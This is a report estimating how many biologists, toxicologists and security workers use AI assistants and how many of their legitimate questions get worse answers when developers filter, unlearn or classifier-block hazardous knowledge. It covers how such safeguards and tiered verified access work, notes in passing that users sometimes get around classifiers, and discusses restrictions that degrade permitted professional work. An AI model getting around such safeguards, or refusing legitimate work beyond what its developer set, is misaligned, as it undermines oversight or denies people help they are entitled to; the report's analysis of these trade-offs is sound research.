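# How Many People Work in Dual-Use Biology, Chemical Safety and Cybersecurity, and How Many of Them Use AI Assistants

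## What is being counted, and why it matters for removing hazardous knowledge

Several developers of AI models keep some hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from the general public, either by removing it from the model or by blocking questions about it. They worry that a capable model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into computer systems. Vaccine researchers, toxicologists and security engineers use the same knowledge in their daily work, and some of them ask questions of AI assistants, the chatbots and coding tools built on these models. If developers remove some virology, toxicology or exploit techniques from a model, how many legitimate questions get a worse answer?

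### Dual-use work

Dual-use work is legitimate work that relies on knowledge that could also help someone cause serious harm. It is a limited part of biology. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) says that scientists can do almost all biological research with minimal risk to society, and that the danger of large-scale harm comes from a few areas, such as engineering new variants of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

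Making a live vaccine is an ordinary example, because scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives this example and also cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. In chemical safety, a toxicologist who advises hospitals on pesticide poisoning has to know how organophosphates block an enzyme that nerves depend on, and nerve agents block the same enzyme. In cybersecurity, an engineer who has repaired a known flaw may want to test the repair by attacking the system with a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). An intruder could use the same code against unrepaired systems.

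The purpose of such a question can't be inferred from its topic, so a question is in scope if its topic is one that a developer has chosen to remove or block, regardless of who asks or why. People in dual-use work also ask many out-of-scope questions. A virologist who wants help with a grant budget or a plotting script should lose little when a developer removes virology knowledge from a model.

### How developers remove or block knowledge

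The earliest point at which a developer can remove hazardous knowledge from a model is before training, by leaving documents on hazardous topics out of the training text. This is called data filtering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch on the remaining text. They first used an existing language model to draw up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then ran a text search to flag every training document that contained two or more of those terms. They dropped all the flagged documents from the main training text, 8.42% of the total. For the last stage of training, they compared a strict filter, which again dropped every flagged document (9.36%), with a milder one, which dropped only 4.96%. The milder filter passed the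 flagged documents to a small text-sorting model trained on expert-labelled examples to tell hazardous biology from general biology. As classified by this model, close to half of what the strict filter removed at this stage was harmless.

The researchers meant to err on that side, and they saw no loss in abilities unrelated to the removed topics. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool, so an honest virologist who pastes in the relevant paper may get much of the lost help back. Developers of models trained on biological sequences also filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants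 and fungi.

In unlearning, a developer trains a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge, using one collection of text to be forgotten and usually another to be retained. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on the first collection, so that the model becomes worse at predicting that text. A network stores related subjects such as virology and immunology in overlapping places, so an update aimed at one can damage the other. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that unlearning methods work well on isolated facts, such as the biographies of invented authors, but severely damage adjacent benign tasks in dual-use fields. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether the overlap causes this damage.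 They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia that differed only in how separate each kept its biology from everything else, then applied three unlearning methods to each. The more separate the biology, the less other knowledge the models lost for a given amount of forgetting.

A classifier is a separate automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those on restricted topics, leaving the model itself unchanged. The user then gets either a refusal or a fallback, in which the system hands the blocked request to a less capable model. Anthropic uses a fallback for Claude Fable 5, whose restrictions cover much of biology and offensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks run on every request and also cover the files and search results that the model reads, so a block can come from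 text the user never typed. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Data filtering and unlearning produce no such notice by themselves, so the model may answer badly without a user who is new to the subject realizing it.

The larger difference for honest users is that a developer can restore access to blocked knowledge, whereas removed knowledge is gone for everyone on that model, including the head of a vaccine laboratory. Under an arrangement known as verified access, the developer can relax the classifier for a person whose identity and work it has checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the response to one request changed with the level of access. The request was for a working exploit of a published flaw, to confirm that a repair had succeeded. The default model flagged or declined it and offered substitutes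 such as a tool that checks software versions. The same model, opened to a vetted defender, wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. It declined to run the attack against a live target, which only the more permissive GPT‑5.5‑Cyber would do. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the policy as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who gets access. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the Mythos 5.2 model for vetted organisations and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model.

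Developers still have reasons to prefer removal. A classifier protects a model only while the developer keeps the classifier running, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can run it without one. Even on a developer's own servers, users sometimes get around the classifier. Filtering is more resistant than other methods to retraining meant to recover the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such retraining on biothreat-related text.

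Some newer methods fall between removing knowledge and blocking access to it. A developer could in principle train one model on filtered text for the public and another on everything for trusted users, but training several large models costs too much. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead added a small module to a single network for each restricted field, and steered what the network learned from that field's text into its module. Switching off the module removes the model's knowledge of the field. They did this for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in a model with 800 million parameters, and the model with a module off performed much like one trained on filtered text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a related technique, tested on the biology in Wikipedia. If a developer used such a method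 in a public product, the knowledge would be removed only for users without clearance. The largest model that Roland and colleagues trained had 5 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the separation would hold in a leading commercial model.

### The calculation

The number of honest questions that get a worse answer is the product of five factors:

$$\text{affected questions per week} = W \times a \times q \times s \times d$$

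| Factor | Meaning | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | Workers: the number of people in the profession or field | Labour statistics, industry headcounts, counts of publishing scientists |
| *a* | Adoption rate: the share of those people who use AI assistants, under a stated definition of use | Surveys, traces of AI-written text in published papers |
| *q* | Questions an average user asks per week | Usage logs, survey answers about frequency |
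| *s* | Share of those questions that are in scope | Usage logs sorted by topic, trigger rates of live classifiers |
| *d* | Share of in-scope questions whose answer gets worse | Removal experiments, comparisons between a restricted model and its fallback |

*W* is also the denominator of *a*. Multiplying the adoption rate from a survey of virologists by the number of all life scientists assumes that other life scientists use AI assistants at the same rate.

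The last factor, *d*, depends heavily on the method. After a refusal, the user has no answer, so nearly every blocked question counts. After a fallback, the weaker model may answer a textbook question as well as the stronger one would, in which case the user loses nothing. A classifier also misses some in-scope questions. With a filtered model, *d* falls if the assistant can look things up.

The formula leaves out some losses. A harmless question that a classifier blocks by mistake is a false positive, which is out of scope by definition, so *s* does not include it. Anthropic deliberately has its classifier block some content that is very likely benign, as a safety margin. Unlearning causes a similar loss when it damages neighbouring knowledge. *PreUnlearn* (2026) argues that existing tests measure this damage too coarsely to show how it spreads from the removed material to the rest of the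 field and on to distant subjects. An estimate has to either add such losses separately or use an explicitly wider scope. The formula also gives every affected question equal weight, although one bad answer may waste five minutes of a user's time and another may cause an experiment to fail.

Errors in the five factors multiply. If every factor is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. Independent errors partly cancel, so if each input is typically off by a factor of two, the product is typically off by a factor of about 4.7 (two to the power of the square root of five). One very uncertain input can also account for most of the error in the product, so knowing *W* to within 10% helps very little when *s* could be off by a factor of ten.

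A less obvious error comes from averaging people's shares of in-scope questions without accounting for how many questions each person asks. Suppose a group of 100 assistant users includes 90 people who each ask 10 questions a week, none in scope, and 10 specialists who each ask 50, half of them in scope. The group asks 1,400 questions a week, of which 250 are in scope. If each person reported in a survey what share of their questions touched restricted topics, the average would be 5%, which would imply only 70 in-scope questions a week. The right value of *s* is the in-scope share of all questions, which is nearly 18% here, and a few heavy users can determine it.

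Restrictions can also distort the evidence. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research, and biologists who follow that advice won't ask it research questions. A low share of biology questions in its logs would partly reflect this restriction.

### Units of counting

Statistical offices count researchers either as heads or as full-time equivalents, a unit of working time in which two half-time researchers count as one. The two counts differ widely where people divide their time, as university staff do between teaching and research. *W* can use either unit if *q* uses the same one. Surveys and logs usually give questions per person, so *W* should then be a headcount, because multiplying by full-time equivalents would give too low a total.

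Surveys of AI use can mislead in a similar way, because many of them measure adoption by company, whereas *a* must be a share of people. A company may report that it uses AI when only one team does. Suppose that 5% of workers use an assistant, spread at random over organisations of 50 people. The chance that an organisation has at least one user is then 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, so a survey of organisations could show near-universal adoption. Such surveys can also underestimate use, since employees may use assistants that their employer has not approved and does not know about.

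AI companies also count use in several units. A message is a single request to the assistant. A session is a run of messages in one sitting or conversation. A task is a piece of work with a goal, such as analysing a suspicious file, and may take one message or several sessions. The *q* in the formula is closest to a count of messages, but developers often publish figures in other units. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, for example, it reported the share of sessions in which its safeguards intervened. If 1% of messages set off a classifier, independently of one another, about 18% of 20-message sessions would contain at least one block. In practice, triggers cluster because a person working on a virus asks about it repeatedly, so the conversion from messages to sessions is uncertain without the logs.

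Fallback also complicates the conversion. After a switch, Anthropic leaves the conversation on the weaker model until the user changes it back, so one in-scope question can lower the quality of every later answer, including answers to questions that no classifier would have blocked. Agents, which are assistants that carry out long tasks by themselves, also weaken the link between the number of people and the number of messages. An engineer may type one instruction and the agent may then make hundreds of requests to the model, any of which can trigger a check. A count of uses from request logs could therefore be hundreds of times higher than a count from the engineer's memory.

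## Counting cybersecurity workers: an industry model and an official range

No single licence, job title or industry defines cybersecurity workers, so estimates of *W*, the number of workers, depend heavily on who does the counting. Experts mostly quote industry estimates from ISC2, a nonprofit association that certifies security professionals, and CyberSeek, a joint project of the US standards agency NIST, the labour-data firm Lightcast and the training body CompTIA. Official US statistics support anything from an eighth of these estimates to about three times as many workers.

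### How ISC2 reached 5.5 million

ISC2 introduced its worldwide workforce estimate in 2019, using a methodology that ISC2 (2022) called proprietary. Its published outline of the method begins with the United States, where it combines three kinds of estimate so that no single estimate dominates the result.

ISC2 estimates the number of cybersecurity workers by combining survey answers on how many security professionals organisations employ with official counts of US businesses in each size class. For example, if the country had 100,000 firms with 50 to 99 staff, and these averaged two security workers each, that size class would add 200,000 people to the estimate. A survey of security workers can't reach firms that have none, so the average comes out too high unless ISC2 corrects for them.

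ISC2 also uses survey findings to adjust other bodies' figures to its own definition, including the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of information security analysts. The adjustment has to be large, because ISC2's US total of 1.3 million is about seven times the bureau's count of fewer than 200,000. Finally, ISC2 projects its totals from previous years forward, which smooths the series but also carries old errors into new estimates.

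ISC2 uses similar methods for other countries, with business data mainly from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Most countries outside the US have no reliable independent count of security workers, so ISC2 substitutes a figure derived from the US baseline. An error in that baseline therefore also affects the estimates for those countries.

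ISC2 (2024) estimated the active workforce at 5.5 million, up 0.1% from 2023. That rise of about 4,400 people is far too small for a model of this kind to detect.

ISC2 describes the total as global, but its method leaves China and India out of the workforce figure for lack of reliable secondary sources, and many other countries also seem to be missing. The estimates for 18 countries in ISC2's 2024 table add up to the full 5.46 million. Only five of the 18 are members of the European Union, and workers in Italy, Poland, Israel and Indonesia seem not to be counted. Some of the estimates are also surprising, such as the 522,000 security workers in Mexico, which is more than in Japan or Germany.

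China and India do appear in the "workforce gap", ISC2's estimate of how many more people organisations need to secure themselves properly. They account for about 65% of the 4.8 million gap in 2024. ISC2 added the gap to the workforce to get a total requirement of 10.2 million, which therefore includes the shortfall in China and India but not their existing staff. It would be a mistake to estimate their existing staff from the gap. In the 18 other countries the gap equals about 30% of the workforce, and the same ratio would give China and India more than 10 million security workers, nearly twice as many as the other countries combined.

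Everyone in ISC2's 2021 sample spent at least 25% of their time on security tasks, according to Security Magazine's *Closing the cybersecurity workforce gap* (2021). If ISC2's workforce estimate uses the same threshold, four network administrators who each spend a quarter of their week on security count as four workers, though their security work adds up to one full-time job.

### Criticism of ISC2, and the end of its headcount

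The 2024 study angered some cybersecurity workers. *ISC2 Workforce Gap Metric Infuriates Cybersecurity Pros* (Bradbury, 2024) reported that Ira Winkler, a security executive and early ISC2 member, accused the association of suggesting that jobs were plentiful when people who had lost theirs were searching for six months to more than a year. Jonathan Care, an industry analyst, objected to the implication that the shortage would disappear if more people held an ISC2 certificate. ISC2 sells those certificates, so it has a financial interest in a large gap.

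ISC2 answered in the study that the gap measures need and is not an estimate of current job openings. Its head of corporate affairs, Andy Woolnaugh, told Bradbury that ISC2 had no reason to publish job numbers because other organisations already did, and that it wanted to "keep the conversation on growth". Jon France, its chief information security officer, conceded that the combination of a growing need and a stagnant workforce felt "a little jarring".

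This is a reasonable defence of the definition, and most of the complaints are about the gap, which isn't part of *W*. But outsiders can't reproduce the headcount because, as Bradbury noted, ISC2 names only some of its outside data sources.

A year later ISC2 stopped publishing both the workforce gap and the headcount. ISC2 (2025), based on a record 16,029 responses, gives no workforce total for the world or for any region or country. It explains only the omission of the gap, saying that respondents now consider a lack of skills a more serious problem than a lack of people. In a companion article, ISC2 (2025) acknowledged that earlier editions had led with workforce size and argued that an organisation's security depends more on skills than on headcount. The study now covers budgets, skills, job satisfaction and AI tools, which 28% of respondents said they had already integrated into their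 operations.

ISC2 (2025) announced that study on 4 December 2025, and the association does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December 2026. The 2024 estimate of 5.5 million workers is therefore the last in the series and is now two years old.

### The official US range

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation, wanted an estimate that others could check and repeat from public data. Its *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024), by researchers at the contractor RTI International, concluded that the United States had between 164,000 and 3,492,000 cybersecurity workers, a 21-fold range.

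The spread comes mostly from how American agencies classify jobs. They use the Standard Occupational Classification, in which only one code, for information security analysts, covers cybersecurity alone. The researchers searched a government database of the tasks and skills in each occupation and found eight more occupations whose workers probably do some security work. They looked up all nine in two large surveys for 2022. In one, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks roughly 1.1 million business establishments about their paid employees. In the other, the Census Bureau asks a sample of households what work people do.

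| Occupation | Employer survey, 2022 | Household survey, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 164,000 | 192,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 533,000 | 651,000 |
| Computer systems analysts | 505,000 | 615,000 |
| Computer occupations, all other | 416,000 | 848,000 |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 326,000 | 235,000 |
| Computer network architects | 174,000 | 112,000 |
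| Computer network support specialists | 169,000 | 697,000 (all computer support specialists) |
| Database administrators and architects (two codes) | 143,000 | 142,000 |
| All nine codes | 2,430,000 | 3,492,000 |

The low end of the 21-fold range comes from the employer survey and the high end from the household survey. Within either survey, the broad count is only 15 to 18 times the narrow one. Coarse categories also explain much of why the household survey's broad total is larger. About half of the million-person difference between the two broad totals is in the row for support specialists, where the Census Bureau appears to count everyone who does computer support and the Bureau of Labor Statistics only those who support networks. Most of the rest is in the row for "all other" computer occupations.

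NCSES regards the top figure as certainly too high, since many database administrators and systems analysts do little or no security work. The bottom figure is too low because it leaves out people in other occupations who do security work. Even the nine codes leave out some of these people. In a survey of US graduates, about 329,000 people held a licence or certificate in computer networking, administration or security, but only 54% of them worked in the nine occupations. The nine codes also exclude software developers, some of whom repair security flaws for a living.

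None of the surveys records how much of a person's job is security, so they can't show where in the range the true number lies. Two industry sources, CyberSeek and ISC2, tried to fill this gap by other means. For 2023, CyberSeek used job advertisements and private data to estimate the US workforce at 1.18 million, and ISC2 estimated it at 1.34 million. Both figures are seven or eight times the narrow official count and between a third and two-fifths of the broad one.

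The two estimates are within 14% of each other, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they are not fully independent. Both projects draw on government labour statistics, and ISC2 told Bradbury that it used some data from the organisations that track job numbers. NCSES declined to rely on either estimate because it could not publish or replicate their methods. It is reasonable to conclude that about 1.2 to 1.3 million Americans have a job with a substantial security component, although nobody outside the two projects can closely examine how they define such a job.

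### Newer counts, and a British check

The official US count of information security analysts has since risen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*, last updated in August 2026, gives 192,900 jobs in 2025 and projects 233,400 by 2035. This count still uses the narrow definition, so it raises the bottom of the range but does not settle where the middle should be.

CyberSeek's figures have changed less than their dates suggest. In July 2025, NIST's *Cybersecurity Workforce Demand* (2025) put the US workforce at 1,251,007, citing CyberSeek's June 2025 release. The number of job openings it lists, 457,398, matches CyberSeek's previous release, so the workforce figure may be older too. CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* (2025) announced CyberSeek's first worldwide estimate, 4.97 million people (range 4.4 to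 5.5 million), which includes IT staff with significant security duties. CyberSeek's home page, *Empowering Careers in Cybersecurity*, still carried that estimate in June 2026.

CyberSeek's range may support ISC2's 5.5 million less than it appears to, because the two may cover different countries. CompTIA presents CyberSeek's range as global and mentions no excluded countries, whereas ISC2's total seems to come from 18. If CyberSeek counted China and India, its estimate for ISC2's 18 countries must be well below 5.5 million.

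Job advertisements are more up to date than any headcount, but they measure hiring rather than employment. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 US security postings in the first nine months of 2026, down 26.4% from the same months of 2025. The number of people employed may have hardly changed, because postings can also fall when fewer people change jobs.

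The United Kingdom offers a better test of ISC2's extrapolation because the government makes its own estimate. *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) put the workforce at about 143,000 in 2024, including security staff in every industry. ISC2's figure for the same year was 349,360, or 2.4 times as many. The government also reported that the workforce grew by about 5%, while ISC2 reported that it fell by 4.9%.

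The government's figure also comes from a model. Its researchers start from the previous year's total (136,800), add graduates, apprentices and people who have retrained, and subtract an estimate of those who left. Any error in the original baseline therefore carries through to later years. The Office for National Statistics counts more directly, through a survey that asks people about their jobs and has had a separate code for cyber security professionals since 2021. Socura's *A wave in cyber* (2026), a security company's analysis of that survey, found 83,700 people under the code in June 2025, up from 28,500 at the end of 2021. The profession is unlikely to have tripled in under four years while the government's broader estimate grew by a few per cent a year. Part of the rise may be people moving from an older IT code to the new one, and estimates for small occupations also vary from survey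 to survey.

The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) counts 69,600 full-time equivalents, but only at the 2,603 firms that sell security products or services, so it leaves out the security teams of banks, hospitals and ministries.

British estimates of the cybersecurity workforce therefore range from about 84,000 to 349,000, with ISC2's the highest. The difference may come more from definitions than from arithmetic errors, since ISC2 includes many people for whom security is only part of the job. It still affects the world total, because if the ratio between ISC2's estimate and the government's were the same in every country outside the US as in Britain, the sum for the 18 countries would fall from 5.5 million to about 3 million.

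### Workers who need offensive knowledge

Many of the people in these totals write policies, manage access to systems, or check regulatory compliance, and seldom need to know how to attack anything. Restrictions on offensive cybersecurity most affect three groups of specialists: penetration testers, who find weak points in a client's systems by attacking them with permission; malware analysts, who take malicious software apart; and vulnerability researchers, who look for unreported flaws.

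US statistics classify penetration testers under "computer occupations, all other", in a subdivision alongside digital forensics analysts and information security engineers. When NCSES reported in 2024, the government had not yet released employment data at that level of detail. The employer survey counts 416,000 people in the whole category. Many of them have nothing to do with security, so the figure is only a very loose upper limit on the number of penetration testers, and some testers may be counted under other codes.

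In ISC2's 2025 survey, security engineers are the largest group of respondents at 7%, followed by IT security managers, IT managers and security consultants at 6% each. The survey's list of 24 job roles doesn't include penetration testers, malware analysts or vulnerability researchers. The listed roles account for 76% of respondents, so at most 24% can hold one of those three titles. If the same share applied to ISC2's US workforce, that would be at most about 310,000 people.

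The true share is probably far lower, but an unlisted role could still be larger than the smallest listed ones, which account for 1% each. If ISC2 had left out only roles too small to round up to 1%, the missing 24% would have to consist of nearly 50 of them, which suggests that it left out some larger roles too. The sample may also under-represent specialists who do technical work, since about half of the respondents were managers, directors or executives. Counting by job title may miss some people who do penetration tests, since a "security engineer" or "security consultant" may spend much of the week on them.

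CyberSeek's breakdown of job advertisements doesn't isolate the group either, because none of the five categories that CompTIA reported is specific to offensive work. The categories come from a government framework of security work. Of the 514,359 US postings in the year to April 2025, 46% fell under "protection and defense" and 4% under "investigation". A posting can fall under several categories, and the average is two and a half.

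Membership figures for bug-bounty platforms, through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, count registered accounts rather than people with offensive skills. Someone can open an account without ever reporting a flaw or join several platforms, and a salaried penetration tester who hunts for bounties at weekends would appear in both the membership and the workforce figures. Membership is therefore a poor substitute for a headcount, although active bounty hunters do belong in *W* and employer surveys are likely to miss many of them.

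Any estimate of the offensive subset therefore depends on a guess about its share of the workforce. The range used here is 1% to 5%, from the share in the smallest roles on ISC2's list to the share in its "security analyst" group. Applied to ISC2's totals for 2024, this gives about 13,000 to 65,000 people in the United States and 55,000 to 270,000 in the 18 countries. If ISC2 overstates the workforce outside the US as much as the British comparison implies, the second range falls to roughly 30,000 to 150,000. The share is uncertain by a factor of five, considerably more than the disagreement over the total.

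People other than the specialists also ask about attacks. An engineer who wants to test a repair with a working exploit may have a defensive job title, and a software developer fixing the flaw may not appear in a security headcount. The share of questions that are in scope, *s*, therefore has to be measured for the same people that *W* counts. Suppose that 40,000 specialists and 1.26 million other security workers in the United States each asked one question, and that half of the specialists' questions and 2% of the others' were in scope. The specialists would ask 20,000 in-scope questions and the others about 25,000, for a total of about 45,000. Multiplying the full 1.3 million workers by the specialists' 50% would give 650,000, more than 14 times the correct total.

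## Counting life scientists, from all researchers to those who handle dangerous pathogens

No organisation counts the world's life scientists, so this report has to estimate *W* for biology from larger and smaller groups that have been counted. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, counts millions of researchers across all fields. The US government has cleared fewer than 9,000 people to handle the pathogens and toxins it considers most dangerous. The number of people who need restricted biological knowledge for their work lies somewhere between these two figures.

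### Researchers in every field

The most familiar total, 8.8 million scientists, is for 2018. NACOSTI's *COUNTRIES SPEND LESS THAN 1% OF GDP ON RESEARCH* (2021), an article from Kenya's national research commission about UNESCO's 2021 science report, gives the more precise figure of 8.854 million full-time researchers. Keulen's *How many scientists are there?*, an answer written for a Dutch science museum, notes that these are full-time equivalents, so the number of people is higher.

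UNESCO's definition of a researcher is fairly broad. Our World in Data, which republishes the series, describes researchers as professionals who create new knowledge, products or methods, or manage projects that do so. Master's and doctoral students count if they do research. Technicians don't, nor do hospital laboratory staff who only run tests.

Medipol University's *Goal 9 • Industry, Innovation and Infrastructure*, a page on the UN's development goals, gives a newer figure of 1,352 researchers per million inhabitants worldwide in 2021, up from 1,143 in 2015. With a world population of 7.9 billion, that implies about 10.7 million researchers in 2021. The same calculation for 2015 gives 8.5 million, slightly above the 8.2 million on a straight line between UNESCO's totals for 2013 (7.8 million) and 2018. The two series therefore seem roughly compatible, and 10 to 11 million is a fair estimate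 for 2021. If growth continued at the 2015 to 2021 rate, the total in 2026 would be near 13 million.

The OECD's data are more recent but cover only its members and some partner economies, so they can't replace UNESCO's world total. They can help estimate the number of technicians, whom UNESCO's total leaves out. DevelopmentAid's *Research and innovation workforce keeps expanding across the OECD* reports that researchers make up 68% of research and development staff on average across the OECD and the EU, and 42% in China. For every 100 researchers, there are therefore about 47 technicians and other support staff on average across the OECD and the EU, and about 138 in China. The omission matters because a technician who grows virus cultures may need a protocol more often than the head of the laboratory does.

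It has other gaps too. Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2021), in *How many researchers are there in the world?*, tried to build a better count and found no usable figures for research spending or researcher numbers in Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. Lassa fever is endemic in Nigeria, so data are missing for one of the countries with the most reason to study a dangerous virus. The American figures are also weak. According to the paper, UNESCO's database extrapolates them from numbers the US government supplied about 20 years earlier, and the original estimate for universities came from a survey of people with doctorates. That survey would have missed the doctoral students whom the definition includes.

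*How many people in the world do research and development?*, a later version of the same work, calls UNESCO's 7.8 million for 2013 "surely an undercount", because it rested on data from the G20 countries, about a tenth of all countries. The figure is too low, but the error may be smaller than this suggests, because the G20 includes the United States, China, Japan and the largest European economies, which employ most of the world's researchers. Converting full-time equivalents to people probably affects the total more than the missing countries do.

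### The share who work in the life sciences

Countries that report researchers by field use six categories: natural sciences, engineering and technology, medical and health sciences, agricultural sciences, social sciences, and humanities and the arts. None of them is "life sciences". Biology is part of the natural sciences, together with physics, chemistry, mathematics and computing. The calculation for one country is therefore

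$$L = M + A + bN$$

where *M*, *A* and *N* are its researchers in medicine, agriculture and the natural sciences, and *b* is the fraction of natural scientists who are biologists. Suppose a country has 100,000 researchers, of whom 15,000 work in medicine, 5,000 in agriculture and 20,000 in the natural sciences. If 40% of the natural scientists are biologists, *L* is 15,000 + 5,000 + 8,000, or 28,000, and the life-science share is 28%.

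A world share would be the average of the national shares, weighted by each country's number of researchers, because an unweighted average would count Estonia as much as China.

Assuming that company researchers work in the same fields as university researchers causes a larger error. Many countries report fields only for universities and government institutes, and sort company staff by industry instead. Universities employ many biologists and medical researchers, while companies employ many engineers and software developers. Suppose that 40% of researchers work in universities and institutes, where 35% are life scientists, and 60% work in companies, where 10% are. Life scientists would then make up 20% of all researchers (0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10%), or 1.8 million of UNESCO's 8.85 million. Applying the 35% share to all researchers would give 3.1 million.

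An assumed range of 15% to 30% allows for both problems. Applied to the 2021 total of 10.7 million, it gives 1.6 to 3.2 million full-time equivalents. If the average life scientist spends three-quarters of a working week on research and the rest on teaching, patients or administration, that is roughly 2 to 4 million people. These figures exclude technicians.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization publishes international statistics on agricultural research. FreshFruitPortal's *FAO's new data domain tracks agricultural R&D trends worldwide* reports that spending reached $50.4 billion in 2023 and that the number of researchers has grown faster than spending, which has grown 1.8% a year. The statistics cover publicly oriented research, so they are of little use for counting the staff of seed and pesticide companies.

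### Checks from job titles and published papers

Job statistics provide a loose check on the range of 2 to 4 million life-science researchers worldwide. An industry count found about 545,000 in the United States. If the country has about a sixth of the world's researchers, the world total would be around 3.3 million, which is within the range. Multiplying by six probably gives too high a total, because the United States spends unusually heavily on biomedical research. Industry counts also tend to define life-science researchers broadly.

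The Bureau of Labor Statistics is a better source because it publishes its definitions. Its occupational counts include about 20,000 microbiologists, 80,000 biological technicians and well over 100,000 medical scientists, who research human disease. Biochemists, zoologists and other biological scientists add roughly another 100,000. The total is somewhat more than 300,000, far below the industry count, which must therefore include people with other job titles.

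The official categories also make some of the most relevant people hard to count. Virologists have no code of their own, so they count as microbiologists. A professor who runs a virology laboratory may count as a university teacher, a doctor who studies infections as a physician, and a programmer who analyses viral genomes as a software developer. Doctoral students on stipends may not be counted at all, because the bureau's employer survey covers only paid employees. So 20,000 is a low estimate of the number of Americans who mainly study microbes.

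Counts of publishing authors can separate virology from the rest of microbiology, which UNESCO and the labour statistics don't do. An analyst sorts the papers or journals in a database by field, then assigns each author to the field where they publish most. Without that last step, a statistician who helped with one paper on influenza would count as a virologist, and an author with papers in both virology and immunology would count twice.

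The count depends heavily on how many papers a person must have published to be included. A laboratory of eight might have one head, two postdoctoral researchers, three doctoral students and two technicians. Over three years, everyone except the technicians might publish at least one paper, so a threshold of one paper would count six people. If the analyst requires five papers, to exclude people who worked in the field only briefly, perhaps only the head and one postdoctoral researcher would be counted.

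Author counts miss scientists at vaccine companies that keep their results private, public health staff who identify pathogens but don't write papers, and anyone in a defence laboratory whose work is classified. They can also be too high, because databases sometimes split one scientist into several records, and a count over ten years includes many people who have since left research. The COVID-19 pandemic also distorted the counts, because hundreds of thousands of authors, many from unrelated fields, wrote about the virus within a couple of years, but few of them became virologists.

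For these reasons, author counts are more useful for estimating proportions than totals. If virologists made up 2% of life-science authors, one could estimate their number by taking 2% of a headcount of life scientists, assuming that virologists are as likely to publish as their colleagues. That assumption is probably reasonable for universities but much less so for industry.

### People cleared to handle dangerous agents

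The best headcount in the field covers a very small group, the people approved to access select agents in the United States. Select agents are several dozen listed pathogens and toxins. An organisation must register with the government to keep or use any of them, and every person with access needs an FBI records check. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, 8,902 people at 230 registered organisations had a valid approval on 31 December 2024. These are individuals, not full-time equivalents.

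The program also breaks the approvals down by employer. Academic institutions had 3,517, federal agencies 2,763, companies 1,221, state and local governments 972, and private non-profit organisations 752. These figures add up to 9,225, about 4% more than the number of people approved, because some people have approval at more than one organisation.

These 8,902 people are approved for access to the agents on the list, which wasn't designed to identify the Americans who need hazardous biological knowledge. It includes threats to farming, such as African swine fever virus and a bacterium that causes blight in rice, and a plant pathologist cleared to work with the rice bacterium may never ask about human disease. The list also leaves out much of ordinary virology. For example, it excludes SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, although it includes certain laboratory hybrids of that virus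 with the original SARS virus. Because approval is based on access rather than profession, it can also cover people who look after infected animals but don't design experiments.

The riskiest work is even rarer. Restricted experiments, such as those that make a select agent resistant to drugs in a way that could compromise treatment, need separate permission. In 2024 the program received two requests for restricted experiments, both to produce versions of botulinum toxin, and approved both.

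People outside the cleared group also encounter these agents, often unexpectedly. Staff in a hospital laboratory may culture a blood sample on an open bench and learn only later that it contained *Brucella* or the bacterium that causes tularaemia. After accidental releases in 2024, 876 people at unregistered organisations received medical checks or treatment, compared with 69 at registered ones. None of them fell ill. The 876 do not regularly use select agents, but staff in their laboratories need to know how to recognise and contain the agents. UNESCO's total also omits most such staff, because diagnostic testing is not research. The United States alone has more than 300,000 clinical laboratory technologists and technicians.

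Outside the United States, the nearest equivalent is a count of laboratories. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) found 51 operating at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, where most staff work in sealed suits with their own air supply. Another three were under construction and 15 were planned, for a total of 69 in 27 countries. The researchers also found 57 laboratories that describe themselves as "BSL-3+", which means level 3 with extra precautions but has no international standard definition. Of these, 55 were operating, bringing the number of working laboratories in the two groups to 106.

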